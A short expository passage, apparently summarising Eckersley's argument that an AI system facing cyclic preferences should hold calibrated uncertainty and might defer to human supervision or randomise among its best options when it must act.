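We can also give each comparison a probability. The four conditions support four comparisons that can't all be correct, so their probabilities of being wrong must add up to at least 100%, and at least one must be 25% or higher. Someone who feels 90% sure of all four comparisons must therefore be overconfident about at least one. For a cycle with m steps, the 25% minimum becomes 1/m.

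A system that is uncertain still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it could ask for human supervision, look for an option that is clearly better, or choose at random among the options most likely to be best, though he admits that none of these is ideal. He also conjectures that powerful systems with uncertain objectives will be less inclined to take power away from people.
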